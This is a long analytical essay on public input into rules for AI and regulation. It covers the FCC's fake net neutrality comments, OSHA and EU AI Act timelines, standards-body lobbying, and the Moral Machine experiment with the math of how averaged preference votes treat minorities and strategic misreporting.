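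Much of the bargaining also happens before the public sees a draft. *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real* (Pierce, 2012) explains that courts reject a proposal that does not adequately foreshadow the final rule. Agencies therefore have to settle most of the content before publishing a proposal. Groups that talk to officials during this period may get a provision into the draft or keep a subject off the agenda. Research that compares proposals with final rules does not measure that influence, so it may underestimate the advantage of organised groups.

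### The 2017 net neutrality comments

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which barred internet providers from slowing or blocking websites and from charging companies more for faster delivery to consumers. The FCC received more than 22 million comments, a record. Nearly 18 million were fake, according to a 2021 report by the New York Attorney General's office (Arbel, Associated Press, 2021).

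About 8.5 million of the fake comments supported repealing the net neutrality rules. They came from a $4.2 million campaign run through Broadband for America, a nonprofit whose members include AT&T, CenturyLink, Charter and Comcast. According to Common Dreams (2021), the campaign hired lead generators, companies that collect consumers' details for marketing. They were supposed to offer gift cards and prize draws to get people to sign up, but nearly all of them invented the responses instead. Next TV reported in *New York AG Report Slams Broadband Net Neutrality Campaign* that investigators found no evidence that the broadband companies knew about the fraud. Three of the lead generators agreed to pay $4.4 million.

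Another 9.3 million fake comments opposed the industry's position. A single college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million of them, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*. The industry's campaign paid about 50 cents for each fake comment, but one student with software produced almost as many. Fake comments outnumbered real ones by more than four to one, so if the FCC had decided the matter by counting comments, neither side's total would have been good evidence of public opinion.

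The FCC adopted the repeal of net neutrality rules in December 2017 and stated that it had not relied on comments without substance. That is consistent with a procedure that weighs arguments, but it did not establish what had happened to the comment record. A year later, Democratic commissioner Jessica Rosenworcel accused the agency of "hiding what it knows about the fraud in our record" (Fortune, 2018). By then, the New York Attorney General's investigation had been open for a year.

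Millions of comments can be useful to whoever pays for them, even if agencies do not count them. The investigators concluded that many of the comments provided "cover" for the repeal. Officials and lobbyists can quote a large total, which can make a decision look popular, or at least contested, to people who will never read the comments.

*Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, argues that the alarm over such comments is excessive and rests on a misunderstanding of the procedure. This is persuasive as a point about law, because an invented statement of support adds no argument for officials to weigh. But it does not help the people whose names appear on comments they never wrote. It also does not reassure an organisation that counts responses, as a company would if it used an open web form to find out which chatbot behaviour most people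 prefer.

Farrell and Schneier, in *Grassroots’ Bot Campaigns are Coming*, note that investigators detected the 2017 fakes because they were relatively crude. They warned in 2021 that AI would be able to produce genuine-seeming comments at scale and drown out real ones. Language models have since made it easy to write a million comments that all differ. It is hard to tell how many of the comments agencies received in 2025 and 2026 came from such models, because a well-written generated comment looks much like a human one, and many people now use a chatbot to help them express views they really hold.

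Generated comments could cause more trouble than the fakes of 2017 if they contain arguments. An agency can answer a million copies of a form letter together, but it may have to address a thousand different technical objections separately, whether or not people wrote them, which would slow rulemaking. The same tools could also reduce the disadvantage that Olson described. If a chatbot cuts the time needed to write a competent comment from an hour to six minutes, the cost to the person in the example falls from $20 to $2, which is less than the $10 at stake. But the comment would still have to raise the chance of defeating the rule by more than 20 percentage points to be worth writing, so faster drafting helps people who already want to take part more than it motivates others to start.

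### How long rules take

The best figures on how long each stage takes concern the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which sets workplace safety standards. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012) examined all 58 significant standards that OSHA completed between 1981 and 2010. They took between 15 months and 19 years, and averaged 93 months. The table's figure for the time before the proposal is the average total minus the average time after the proposal.

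| Period | Standards | Months before proposal | Months from proposal to final rule | Total months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1980s | 24 | 40 | 30 | 70 |
| 1990s | 23 | 68 | 50 | 118 |
| 2000s | 10 | 55 | 36 | 91 |
| 1981–2010 | 58 | 54 | 39 | 93 |

More than half the time the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) takes to issue a standard passes before the public can comment on a draft. OSHA has to show that the standard is technologically and economically feasible in every industry it affects. Staff visit workplaces to gather evidence, generally only where the employer agrees. Designing a survey of an industry and getting it approved by the Office of Management and Budget takes at least a year. Consulting a panel of small businesses can add several months.

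The 39 months after the proposal also include much more than the comment period. OSHA holds public hearings where participants may cross-examine witnesses, then reviews the evidence, revises the text and sends it to OMB. The standard for scaffolds in construction took the longest. OSHA began work in July 1977, published a proposal in November 1986 and issued the final rule in August 1996. A two-month comment period would have been about 1% of that time.

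OSHA is unusually slow. It takes 50% longer than the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set a standard, according to EHS Today's *GAO Chief*. In its 2009 report, GAO examined 16 major or otherwise significant rules from four other agencies, including the EPA, and found that they took about four years on average, ranging from about one year to nearly 14. It cautioned that these rules were not representative. Pierce cites a study of 90 EPA rules on toxic air pollution by Wendy Wagner, Katherine Barnes and Lisa Peters, who found that the rules took an average of four years before the proposal and one and a half years after it. The EPA also kept changing many of these rules for years after they were final, in response to petitions and lawsuits.

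Agencies can finish rules faster when Congress or the courts set deadlines. Nine of the 58 OSHA standards had such timetables, and they took an average of 55 months, about half as long as the others. This was partly because Congress exempted at least three of the nine from certain procedures. *A Race for the Regs*, which covers federal rules from 1997 to 2014, also finds that agencies finish sooner under unified government, and sooner still when a statute sets a deadline. Officials and experts told GAO that shifting priorities were one of the main causes of delay at OSHA. When the agency concentrated on one standard, work on several others slowed.

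Delays in rulemaking can be dangerous. According to 2012 testimony to the Senate HELP Committee, the US Chemical Safety Board recommended that OSHA issue a rule to prevent combustible dust explosions in workplaces. Two years after the recommendation, while OSHA was still working on the rule, exploding sugar dust killed 14 people at a refinery near Savannah, Georgia. Three years after that, iron dust killed five more workers elsewhere. A rule might not have saved these workers, but without one OSHA could not enforce the board's recommended precautions as a specific standard.

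### Does procedure cause the delay?

Many legal scholars blame the rulemaking procedure for the delay. In 1992 Thomas McGarity argued that rulemaking had "ossified" since the mid-1970s as courts, presidents and Congress added requirements. Under hard look review, he said, agencies had to assemble huge records and write long justifications in case somebody sued. They then took years to finish rules, gave up on some proposals and looked for ways to avoid rulemaking.

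Yackee and Yackee (2012) tested this with rules from the Department of the Interior, whose work ranges from national parks to mining and endangered species. They matched 2,792 proposals from 1950 to 1990 with the resulting final rules, then compared the years before and after McGarity's turning point.

| | 1950–1975 | 1976–1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals that became final rules | 89% | 88% |
| Final rules finished within 200 days of proposal | about 80% | about 40% |
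| Final rules finished within one year of proposal | about 90% | about 65% |
| Average length of a National Park Service final rule | 849 words | 4,014 words |

The department also issued over 50% more proposals and final rules a year in the later period than between 1955 and 1975. New laws, especially the Endangered Species Act of 1973, explain some of this growth. Rules took longer to complete, but the department still finished most of them less than a year after proposing them, and only 17 in the whole dataset took five years or more. Yackee and Yackee conclude that the evidence for serious or widespread ossification is mixed and relatively weak.

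Pierce, who had long accepted the ossification argument, replied that their measurements begin with the proposal and so omit the stage before it, which is often the longest. Most of the rules they counted were also routine, and he says ossification affects only controversial, high-stakes rules, roughly the 100 a year that the White House classes as economically significant. A thousand uncontested rules finished in months are therefore weak evidence about how long these take.

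Both objections are fair, and Yackee and Yackee acknowledge these limits. But Pierce goes too far when he uses the EPA figures to suggest that most of the Interior rules took six to eight years. He takes the ratio of time before the proposal to time after it from contested air pollution rules and applies it to rules he has just described as mostly uncontroversial. He also concedes that nobody had systematically studied a large set of economically significant rules. The argument that procedure stalls important rules therefore rests mainly on case studies, supported by OSHA's record.

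Wider comparisons give little support to the ossification argument, which holds that procedural requirements slow rulemaking. In *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, Yackee and Yackee (2010) studied all active federal rule-writing agencies from 1983 to 2006 and found that procedural constraints may even speed rules up, although the effect may fade or reverse as a proposal gets older. The Regulatory Review's *In Search of Slowness* (2012) cites an analysis of 150 EPA rules by Neil Kerwin and Scott Furlong, who found barely any association between OMB review and how long a rule took. In *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, Yackee and Yackee (2025) surveyed 1,460 state agency leaders and found that agencies issue many rules.

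These studies concern the extra requirements more than public comment. Nearly all the rules went through notice and comment, so there is no comparable group without it to show how much time it adds. The timing figures suggest that the comment period itself adds little time, but that preparing a draft that can withstand criticism and then answering the criticism add a great deal. For an AI developer, a dispute over how a chatbot should handle abortion would probably resemble Pierce's hundred contested rules more than a routine change at a national park.

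### What the extra time buys

Agencies use some of the extra time to explain their decisions. When the National Park Service changed a rule for Zion and Bryce Canyon in 1959, it said only that it had considered all relevant matters, without saying what they were or whether anyone had commented. When it restricted signs and structures in Lafayette Park, opposite the White House, in 1986, it wrote nearly 6,000 words summarising and answering the comments. Readers and judges can check whether the agency dealt with an objection to the later rule. Commenters can also catch mistakes before a rule takes effect. But longer explanations are not necessarily better, and some of those words are there mainly to protect the agency in court.

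OSHA's experience shows why an agency might want that protection. Its fastest standard, finished in 15 months, updated the limits on workers' exposure to hazardous substances in January 1989, but a court later struck down the whole standard. The ergonomics standard took more than eight years, and Congress overturned it, so careful preparation does not protect a standard from a political majority that objects to it.

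Most defeats in court are less damaging. William Jordan followed 61 cases between 1985 and 1995 in which the federal appeals court in Washington, DC, sent a rule back to an agency. The agency recovered at least part of what it had wanted in all but five, and often it just had to explain the rule better. This suggests that agencies may spend years guarding against defeats they could repair fairly quickly. A quick repair is not guaranteed, however. After losing twice in court over its first benzene standards, OSHA took seven years to issue a permanent one.

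## The European Union's AI Act: consultation, lobbying and postponed duties

OSHA's standards took 93 months on average. The European Union's AI Act will take about 79 months from the published proposal until its main duties for companies apply. Its stages are distinct enough to show that little of that time was spent consulting the public. The Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. It also settles some questions of value by law. For example, it generally bars employers from using AI to read workers' emotions.

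The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The elected European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, then had to agree on a text. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin at different times. In July 2026, Parliament and the Council postponed some of them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The dates below come from The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) and European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026.

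| Duties | Apply from | Months after the 2021 proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 | 45 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | 51 |
| Telling users that they are dealing with an AI system | 2 August 2026 | 63 |
| High-risk uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring | 2 December 2027 | 79 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices and lifts | 2 August 2028 | 87 |

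### Where the time went

The duties for high-risk AI take the longest to start. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, will have to manage the software's risks and run a quality management system. Under the original Act, these duties would have started on 2 August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and a year later for AI in products.

| Stage | Months, recruitment and similar uses | Months, AI in products |
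|---|---|---|
| Negotiation and adoption, April 2021 to August 2024 | 39 | 39 |
| Preparation time in the original Act | 24 | 36 |
| Postponement | 16 | 12 |
| Total | 79 | 87 |

None of these stages was a public consultation. The Commission held its main one between February and June 2020, before it wrote the proposal. Counting from that February raises the total for recruitment to 93 months, of which the consultation took four, or about 4%. The true share is somewhat higher because officials also had to read the answers, but it would have to be several times higher to explain much of the delay.

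Consulting people more carefully need not take much longer. About 150 randomly selected citizens from all 27 member states recently spent three months on a panel about democracy, which also covered AI, and gave the Commission 23 recommendations, according to The Brussels Times' *EU citizens demand tougher safeguards for democracy*. The Commission said the proposals would inform its work, which commits it to very little. The panel had no part in the AI Act, but it gives a rough idea of how long a randomly selected group needs.

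Members of Parliament represent voters, and so, less directly, do the ministers in the Council. If elected politicians are the main form of public input, then democracy accounts for all 39 months of negotiation, about half the total. That slowness is a fair complaint about legislatures, but it has little bearing on a company that surveys people about its chatbot, because the company doesn't need 27 governments to agree with the answers.

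The same institutions can also work much faster. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), the first version of the Omnibus, came out on 19 November 2025. According to Garrigues' *The AI Digital Omnibus Regulation has been published*, the Council gave its final approval on 29 June 2026 and the law took effect on 27 July. That was just over eight months, about a fifth of the time the original Act took. Amending a law is easier than writing one, but the negotiators also had a deadline, because the high-risk duties would otherwise have begun on 2 August.

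### The late standards

The Act states the high-risk duties in general terms and leaves much of the technical detail to harmonised standards, which two private organisations, CEN and CENELEC, write at the Commission's request. Once the Commission has approved a standard and published a reference to it, authorities presume that a company following the standard has met the corresponding duty (a "presumption of conformity"). Without a standard, the company has to work out for itself what the law requires and persuade the authorities that it has complied.

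The Commission asked for the standards in May 2023, a year before the law was final, and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. The first standard, on quality management, came out in October 2026, about 18 months after the original deadline. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) confirms that companies following it will be presumed to meet the Act's quality management duty. The other standards are still in development.

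The European Commission described some of the difficulties in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. When officials reviewed all the draft standards in February 2025, they found problems with the level of technical detail, the scope and how the standards fitted together. Officials also considered an existing international standard for AI management, ISO/IEC 42001, but rejected it because its concept of risk and overall purpose differ from the Act's. The Commission did not blame the delay on the consumer groups and trade unions that take part in the work, though reaching consensus with them may add some time.

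The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Omnibus itself, attributes the postponement to the late arrival of standards and other guidance, and to member states' delay in setting up the authorities that will enforce the Act. Both problems were real, but neither made postponement necessary. The Act allows the Commission to write its own "common specifications" if standards are missing or inadequate. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning to do so, although it might issue guidance to fill the gaps.

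Legislators also chose fixed new dates, as The Legal 500 points out, so the recruitment duties will apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready. They could have kept the August 2026 date regardless of the standards, but companies would then have had no agreed way to show that they had met the duties, which would probably have been hardest on small firms. The delay instead burdens people such as job applicants, who go without the protection for another 16 months.

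If a company lawfully sells one copy of its hiring software before 2 December 2027, it may keep selling the same version to private employers after that date without meeting the new duties, until it significantly changes the design. This gives companies with finished products a reason to release them before then.

Consultation had a clearer effect on another part of the Omnibus. The original Act obliged companies to ensure that staff who work with AI understand it well enough. Legislators weakened this to a duty to take measures that support such understanding, without guaranteeing any level of it. They cited the burden on smaller firms and the experience of stakeholders, whom they did not name. By Olson's argument, companies would be the most likely to come forward, because a company knows what it spends on training, while a customer who might benefit from better-trained staff probably doesn't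 know that the rule exists. The companies may still have been right that a strict duty made little sense for a small shop with one chatbot.

### Who writes the standards

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee for AI standards, JTC 21, in June 2021. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate influence in the EU, argues that a few large companies dominate the work. *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*, an unsigned article, reports that of the 143 committee members the group examined, 55% represented companies or consultancies, 16% came from universities and 9% from civil society.

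The Commission disputes this finding. It cites a questionnaire that one of the committee's task groups launched in March 2025, according to which civil society, public authorities, academics and independent experts make up more than half of the experts. The two results are closer than they look, because Corporate Europe Observatory would not have found a corporate majority if it had classed about eight of the 143 committee members it examined as independent experts instead of consultants. Experts may also have been free to ignore the questionnaire, in which case self-selection could have affected the result.

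Outsiders can't easily find out who the experts work for. The committee's internal platform shows which national standards body appointed each expert but not who employs them, and the Commission says it has no official statistics. The group wants the Commission to publish experts' affiliations and make consultants disclose their clients. This would be a modest change, and without it outsiders can't tell whether an independent consultant works for a hospital or for a company whose products the standard will cover.

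The Commission also defends industry's role, arguing that turning legal duties into technical requirements takes specialist knowledge and that companies are the main users of the resulting standards. This argument is persuasive for questions such as whether a test gives the same result twice, but less so if a standard has to settle how much worse a hiring system may perform for one group of applicants than for another, because engineers have no special authority on what counts as fair.

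Membership numbers are only a rough guide to influence. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group on quality management, the subject of the first published standard. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer association ANEC has experts in every working group. ECOS, an environmental coalition, mostly follows the work from a distance. Commission officials attend as observers but don't vote or draft.

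The EU pays these four organisations to take part in standards work of all kinds. ANEC receives an average of €1.37 million a year in operating grants, ECOS €833,000 and the trade unions €366,000. Small Business Standards has received €1.65 million in grants for specific activities. The Commission says that such funding covers most of their costs, but accepts that they still struggle with how long the work takes and what it costs to stay involved.

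An expert who gave one day a week to the AI standards between the request in May 2023 and the first publication in October 2026 would spend nearly 180 working days on them, for one finished standard. A large company can make this part of an engineer's job, while a small charity would have to give up something else. A slow standards committee therefore favours organisations that can afford to keep sending someone, whereas the speed of an open web form favours the people who are keenest to respond.

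The committee's confidentiality makes its influence harder to study than that of commenters on American rules. Anyone may comment on a draft European standard during the public enquiry stage, but the committee's minutes and working documents stay private. The European Court of Justice held in 2024 that the public has an overriding interest in access to harmonised standards because they form part of EU law. The Commission replies that the ruling does not cover drafts or minutes, because a draft has no legal effect until the Commission publishes its reference, and that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. That may be correct as law, but it means the public gains access too late to influence the text.

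Corporate Europe Observatory first questioned the Commission in December 2024 and later complained to the Ombudsman. On 27 November 2026, the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). The first standard had been published a month earlier.

### General-purpose models and the code of practice

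The 2021 proposal sorted AI systems mainly by the risks of their use. That works for software with one purpose, but people can use the same chatbot to rank job applicants and to plan a birthday party. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, 19 months after the proposal and about 18 months before the legislators signed the Act. Parliament and the Council added a chapter on general-purpose models, including those behind such chatbots. Developers of these models now have to keep technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training material.

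A faster legislature might have finished the Act before ChatGPT appeared and then had to amend it. The long negotiation therefore had an unplanned benefit, though legislators would still have missed a product released just after the signing. The Omnibus suggests that finishing early and amending later could work about as well, if legislators treat the amendment as urgent.

The rules for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025, 28 months before the recruitment duties, even though legislators added them to the Act after those duties. Developers of these models did not have to wait for harmonised standards, which the Commission had not requested by October 2026. The Commission relies instead on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, which companies can use to show that they comply. The code gives no presumption of conformity, so it offers companies less legal protection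 than a harmonised standard would.

The code was late too, and it drew a similar complaint about access. The Commission had hired consultancies to support the drafting, and *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reports that campaign groups including Corporate Europe Observatory said these firms had conflicts of interest. A consultant who writes none of the rules can still affect them, for example by deciding how to summarise other people's comments. The European Ombudsman's *The European Commission's compliance with the EU Staff Regulations* (2026) concerns another such complaint, from four civil society organisations that objected to the Commission's choice of a special envoy for industrial AI.

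These are allegations by campaigners, and a conflict of interest does not by itself show that a company got what it wanted. To show that, someone would have to find provisions that changed in a company's favour and trace the change to the consultants or the envoy. Counting lobbyists' meetings or spending would not show it either, just as counting campaign money in the United States does not show what the money achieved.

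### The ban on AI-generated intimate imagery

Legislators used the Omnibus both to postpone the high-risk duties and to ban AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026, about a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus and just over four months after it became law.

The ban covers apps made for this purpose, often called nudification apps. It also covers a general image generator if users can foreseeably and repeatedly get such images from it and the provider has no reasonable and adequate safeguards. A provider that trains its model to refuse these requests, filters the output and corrects failures may therefore still sell the system. Users break the law if they deliberately generate the banned material, even with a system that is otherwise legal.

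Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of Parliament who helped design the ban, said that the Commission had lacked the tools and perhaps the determination to deal with the problem, according to Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). The same article links Grok, the chatbot built into Elon Musk's social network X, to millions of sexually explicit images made without consent. Legislators could act quickly partly because they did not wait for a technical standard, and probably also because few people would openly defend making such images. Getting a majority to agree on how a chatbot should discuss abortion would be much harder.

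A ban passed quickly still has to be enforced. Companies face fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover. The Brussels Times reported in *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) that on the ban's first day the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing about nudification apps on their services. Philipp Hacker, a law professor, expects the ban to make such images harder to create, but authorities may struggle to reach services based outside the EU.

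The Commission is consulting the public on draft guidelines for applying the ban and will accept comments until 8 January 2027, five weeks after the ban took effect. The consultation therefore does not delay the ban further, but it comes too late to change the ban itself. Until the Commission finishes the guidelines, companies have to judge for themselves which safeguards are adequate.

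## The Moral Machine: averaging the answers of volunteers

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and other universities opened a website called the Moral Machine, which asked the public how an AI system should behave. It showed visitors a self-driving car with failed brakes and asked them who should die. Some of the researchers then worked with colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University to turn the answers into a voting system that could make such choices for a car. The system is simple enough that anyone can work out on paper how much influence a minority would have.

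### The dilemmas and the people who answered

In one dilemma, the car can stay on course and kill three pedestrians crossing against the signal, two elderly men and an elderly woman, or swerve and kill its passengers, a man, a woman and a boy. Visitors clicked on the outcome they preferred. Each session had 13 dilemmas, which varied nine factors, including the victims' number, age, sex, fitness and social status and whether they were crossing legally. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports that the site had collected 39.61 million decisions from 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories by December 2017.

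Visitors most strongly preferred to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They were 49 percentage points more likely to spare a younger character than an older one. They also weakly preferred executives over homeless people and athletes over overweight people. Official German guidelines from 2017 reject any distinction based on personal features such as age, which conflicts with one of the visitors' strongest preferences. Awad and colleagues say that a government that gives children no priority will have to explain why and should expect a backlash when a car kills a child, though they do not argue that governments must follow the public on this.

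The researchers set the agenda by choosing the factors and offering only two outcomes each time. In the dilemmas, someone who thought a car should ignore social status could only apply some other rule, such as always staying on course, and hope that it showed in their answers. An optional survey afterwards let users state how much each factor mattered to them, but the researchers did not analyse those statements in their article.

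Anyone with an internet connection could take part, so the participants selected themselves. About a quarter of them gave details about themselves. Of these, only 27% were women, and most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s. One country supplied 448,125 participants, about a fifth of the total, while the fewest from any of the 130 countries that the researchers analysed separately was 101.

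To see whether the surplus of young men mattered, the researchers reweighted the American answers to match census data on sex, age, income and education. Eight of the nine preferences kept their direction and order. The exception was the choice between passengers and pedestrians, where the preference was weak anyway. The researchers also analysed survey answers from 492,921 participants worldwide. Men and women leaned the same way on all nine factors, as did older and younger people, richer and poorer people, and conservatives and progressives. This is fairly good evidence that the surplus did not reverse the main results.

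Reweighting cannot correct for any special interest participants had in driverless cars or moral puzzles. Awad and colleagues warn policymakers not to treat the data as conclusive evidence of what society prefers. In their accepted manuscript, they also hope the experiment will prompt governments to hold inclusive public consultations.

### How the voting system worked

Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 of the website's comparisons, from 1,303,778 people. They described each outcome by 23 numbers, such as how many people would die and how many of them were girls or doctors. For each voter, they estimated a weight for each number, and these weights make up the voter's preference vector. The voter's score for an outcome is the sum of its 23 numbers, each multiplied by its weight.

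The model allows for inconsistent answers. If **β** is a voter's vector and **x** and **z** describe two outcomes, the voter picks **x** with probability Φ(**β** · (**x** − **z**)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The probability is 50% if the outcomes score equally and 84% if **x** scores one point higher. The researchers chose the weights that made each voter's answers most likely, then averaged the 1.3 million vectors. A car facing an accident would score its options with the average vector and take the highest-scoring one, but only if it had no technical way to avoid the dilemma and the law did not settle the matter.

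Averaging voters' weights can give a different result from counting their votes. Suppose a car must kill either three adults or one adult and one child. Two voters give each death a weight of −1 and ignore age, so they prefer the second outcome. A third voter also gives each death −1 but adds −6 for a child, and so prefers the first. The averaged weights are −1 for each death and an extra −2 for a child, which gives the first outcome −3 and the second −4. The car therefore kills the three adults, although two of the three voters preferred the second outcome.

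The third voter wins because of the size of one weight. In this model, people who answer very consistently get larger weights, so they have more influence on the average. Their consistency may partly reflect how strongly they feel, but it may also come from applying a simple rule.

Noothigattu and colleagues also proved that, once they had the average vector, most common voting rules would accept the same winner. The proof applies to the model that replaces the voters, which places every outcome on a single scale. It doesn't show that different counting rules would produce the same result from the voters' own ballots. Averaging the vectors removes conflicts such as the circle of preferences among the 23 voters before any voting rule applies.

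They tested how much this simplification changed the results by comparing the average vector's choices with those of a Borda count, which awards points by rank, over rankings drawn from the individual models. The two methods agreed in 98.2% of cases with two options and 95.1% with ten. This supports the averaging step, but the test did not check the individual models, which rest on about 14 answers per person. In simulations with ten features instead of 23, the researchers needed 30 answers per voter to identify the right winner 84.3% of the time, and 100 to reach 92.4%. They expected much of the noise to cancel out across voters, which is reasonable for random mistakes but not for mistakes that many people share.

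The website gathered nearly 40 million decisions in 18 months, and the researchers could calculate the average in advance so that a car could use it in a split second. Slowness was therefore less of a risk than the answers going out of date. Awad and colleagues note in their manuscript that people answered before self-driving cars had faced such dilemmas on the road, and that preferences may change once the cars' decisions kill identifiable people.

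### How much a minority gets

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) examines what averaging does when people disagree. It models a population of two groups, with the minority making up a share *a* of the population. Members of each group share the same preference vector. Both vectors have the same length, so only their directions matter.

The angle between two vectors measures how much the groups disagree. At 0 degrees they always choose the same outcome, at 90 degrees they disagree on half of all pairs, and at 180 degrees they disagree on every pair. In general, they disagree on a share equal to the angle divided by 180. The average vector lies between the two groups' vectors, and whenever its choice differs from the majority's, it matches the minority's. The minority's share of the disputed cases is therefore:

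angle between the majority's vector and the average ÷ angle between the two groups' vectors

If *a* is the minority's share and *φ* is the angle between the groups, the tangent of the angle between the average and the majority's vector is *a* sin *φ* / (1 − *a* + *a* cos *φ*). For a minority of 30% at 90 degrees, the tangent is 0.3/0.7, so the angle is about 23 degrees. Dividing that by 90 shows that the minority wins about 26% of the disputes. At 150 degrees, the average is only about 19 degrees from the majority's vector, and the minority wins about 12.5%.

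The minority thus gets less than its 30% share even if everyone answers honestly, and it loses most when the two groups disagree most. At 150 degrees, most of the minority's vector points directly against the majority's. That part shortens the average without changing its direction, so it doesn't affect any decision. At 180 degrees, this is true of the whole vector, so the minority wins no decisions.

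Self-selection can turn this to the minority's advantage. Suppose the group that makes up 30% of the population responds at 3.5 times the rate of everyone else and so gives 60% of the answers. The same formula then applies with *a* = 0.6.

| Angle between the groups | Pairs on which they disagree | Disputes the 30% group wins with 30% of the answers | Disputes it wins with 60% of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
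| 30° | 17% | 30% | 60% |
| 60° | 33% | 28% | 61% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% | 63% |
| 120° | 67% | 21% | 66% |
| 150° | 83% | 12.5% | 74% |

At 150 degrees, the share of disputes the group wins rises from 12.5% to 74% because of who responded, though nobody changed their mind or lied. The other 70% of the population wins only about a quarter. Averaging therefore makes self-selection worse than the raw response figures suggest, since the group supplied 60% of the answers but wins 74% of the disputes.

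If each dilemma were instead decided by a straight majority vote, the group would win no disputes with 30% of the answers and all of them with 60%. Averaging therefore gives a minority more influence than majority rule does, but less than the proportional share that Feffer and colleagues use as their standard.

### What happens if people misreport

People who understand the system can gain by misreporting their preferences. Suppose a minority gives 30% of the answers, its true vector is at 90 degrees to the majority's, and the majority answers honestly. If the minority exaggerates and reports a vector at about 115 degrees, the average moves from 23 to 25 degrees, and the share of disputes the minority wins rises from 26% to 28%. If its true vector is at 150 degrees, it does better by moderating its report to the same 115 degrees, which raises its share from 12.5% to about 17%.

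Feffer and colleagues prove that, whatever the minority reports, the majority can respond with a vector that puts the average exactly on its own true preference. For example, if a minority with 30% of the answers reports a vector 90 degrees from the majority's true one, the majority can cancel the distortion by reporting a vector about 25 degrees to the other side. The majority then wins every dispute. The minority cannot do the same in general, because it can turn the average by at most about 25 degrees from whatever the majority reports.

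They then looked for a pure-strategy Nash equilibrium, a pair of reports from which neither group could gain by changing its own report alone. In any such equilibrium the majority wins every dispute, because otherwise it would change its report. But an equilibrium exists only if the angle between the groups is less than 180° − arcsin(*a*/(1 − *a*)), which is about 155 degrees for a minority of 30% and about 125 degrees for one of 45%. At larger angles, the minority can gain by pulling the average round from the opposite side. The majority then changes its report to block this, the minority switches sides again, and the cycle repeats indefinitely.

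For this result, the majority is whichever group supplies most of the answers. If the keen 30% supply 60% of the answers, they can cancel out everyone else's.

It is less clear that real people would behave this way. Feffer and colleagues argue informally that members of a group need not coordinate, as long as each knows the direction of the average and the sizes of the groups. But one voter among 1.3 million barely moves the average, so most people have little reason to work out a false answer, just as they have little reason to spend an hour commenting on a federal rule. An organised campaign that tells its supporters how to answer is more plausible. The Moral Machine would have helped such a campaign somewhat, because it showed users how their priorities compared with the average of everyone before them. The proof shows that the method can be manipulated, but it is not evidence that anyone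 manipulated the website.

### The median and the random person

Feffer and colleagues compare averaging with two other rules. One, the coordinate-wise median, sets each weight to the middle value when everyone's are ranked. An individual cannot gain by exaggerating, because a value already above the middle has the same effect however high it goes. A group can still gain if its members coordinate. If there are two groups and the members of each agree, the middle value always belongs to the larger group, so the majority wins every dispute even when everyone is honest.

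The other rule picks one person at random and applies that person's preferences to everyone. Nobody has a reason to lie, since their own answers may be the ones applied, and there is a 30% chance that the person picked belongs to a 30% minority. The table shows the share of disputes that this minority can expect to win under each rule if everyone answers honestly.

| Rule | With 30% of the answers | With 60% of the answers | Can one person gain by misreporting? |
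|---|---|---|---|
| Average vector | 26% at 90°, 12.5% at 150° | 63% at 90°, 74% at 150° | Yes |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0% | 100% | No |
| Randomly chosen person | 30% | 60% | No |

The random rule is the only one that gives each group influence in proportion to its answers, but economists have long disliked it because it leaves so much to chance. If a developer draws one person for all its cars, the minority has a 30% chance of deciding how every car behaves and otherwise has no influence. Drawing a new person for each accident would even this out over time, but two cars in identical situations might then do opposite things. Many people would find either version hard to accept for life-and-death decisions.

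None of the rules corrects for self-selection, because each starts from the answers it receives, so a developer would still need a representative sample.

### How far the two-group model applies

Real populations are more varied than two uniform blocs. The same person may be in the majority on children and in the minority on jaywalkers. If opinions also vary within each group, the median may differ from the majority bloc's view, so the result that the majority wins everything depends partly on the model's assumption of uniform groups. Feffer and colleagues made that assumption to keep the analysis clear, and they say the problems do not simply disappear when views vary within groups. That is plausible, but their proofs do not cover such cases.

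The model also assumes that dilemmas are spread evenly in every direction, so each kind of disagreement comes up equally often. In reality, some conflicts will arise far more than others, and a minority may care much more about winning a few of them than about its overall share. The model also simplifies by making all vectors the same length. In Noothigattu and colleagues' system, lengths could differ, so a small group with very consistent answers could get more than the formula predicts.

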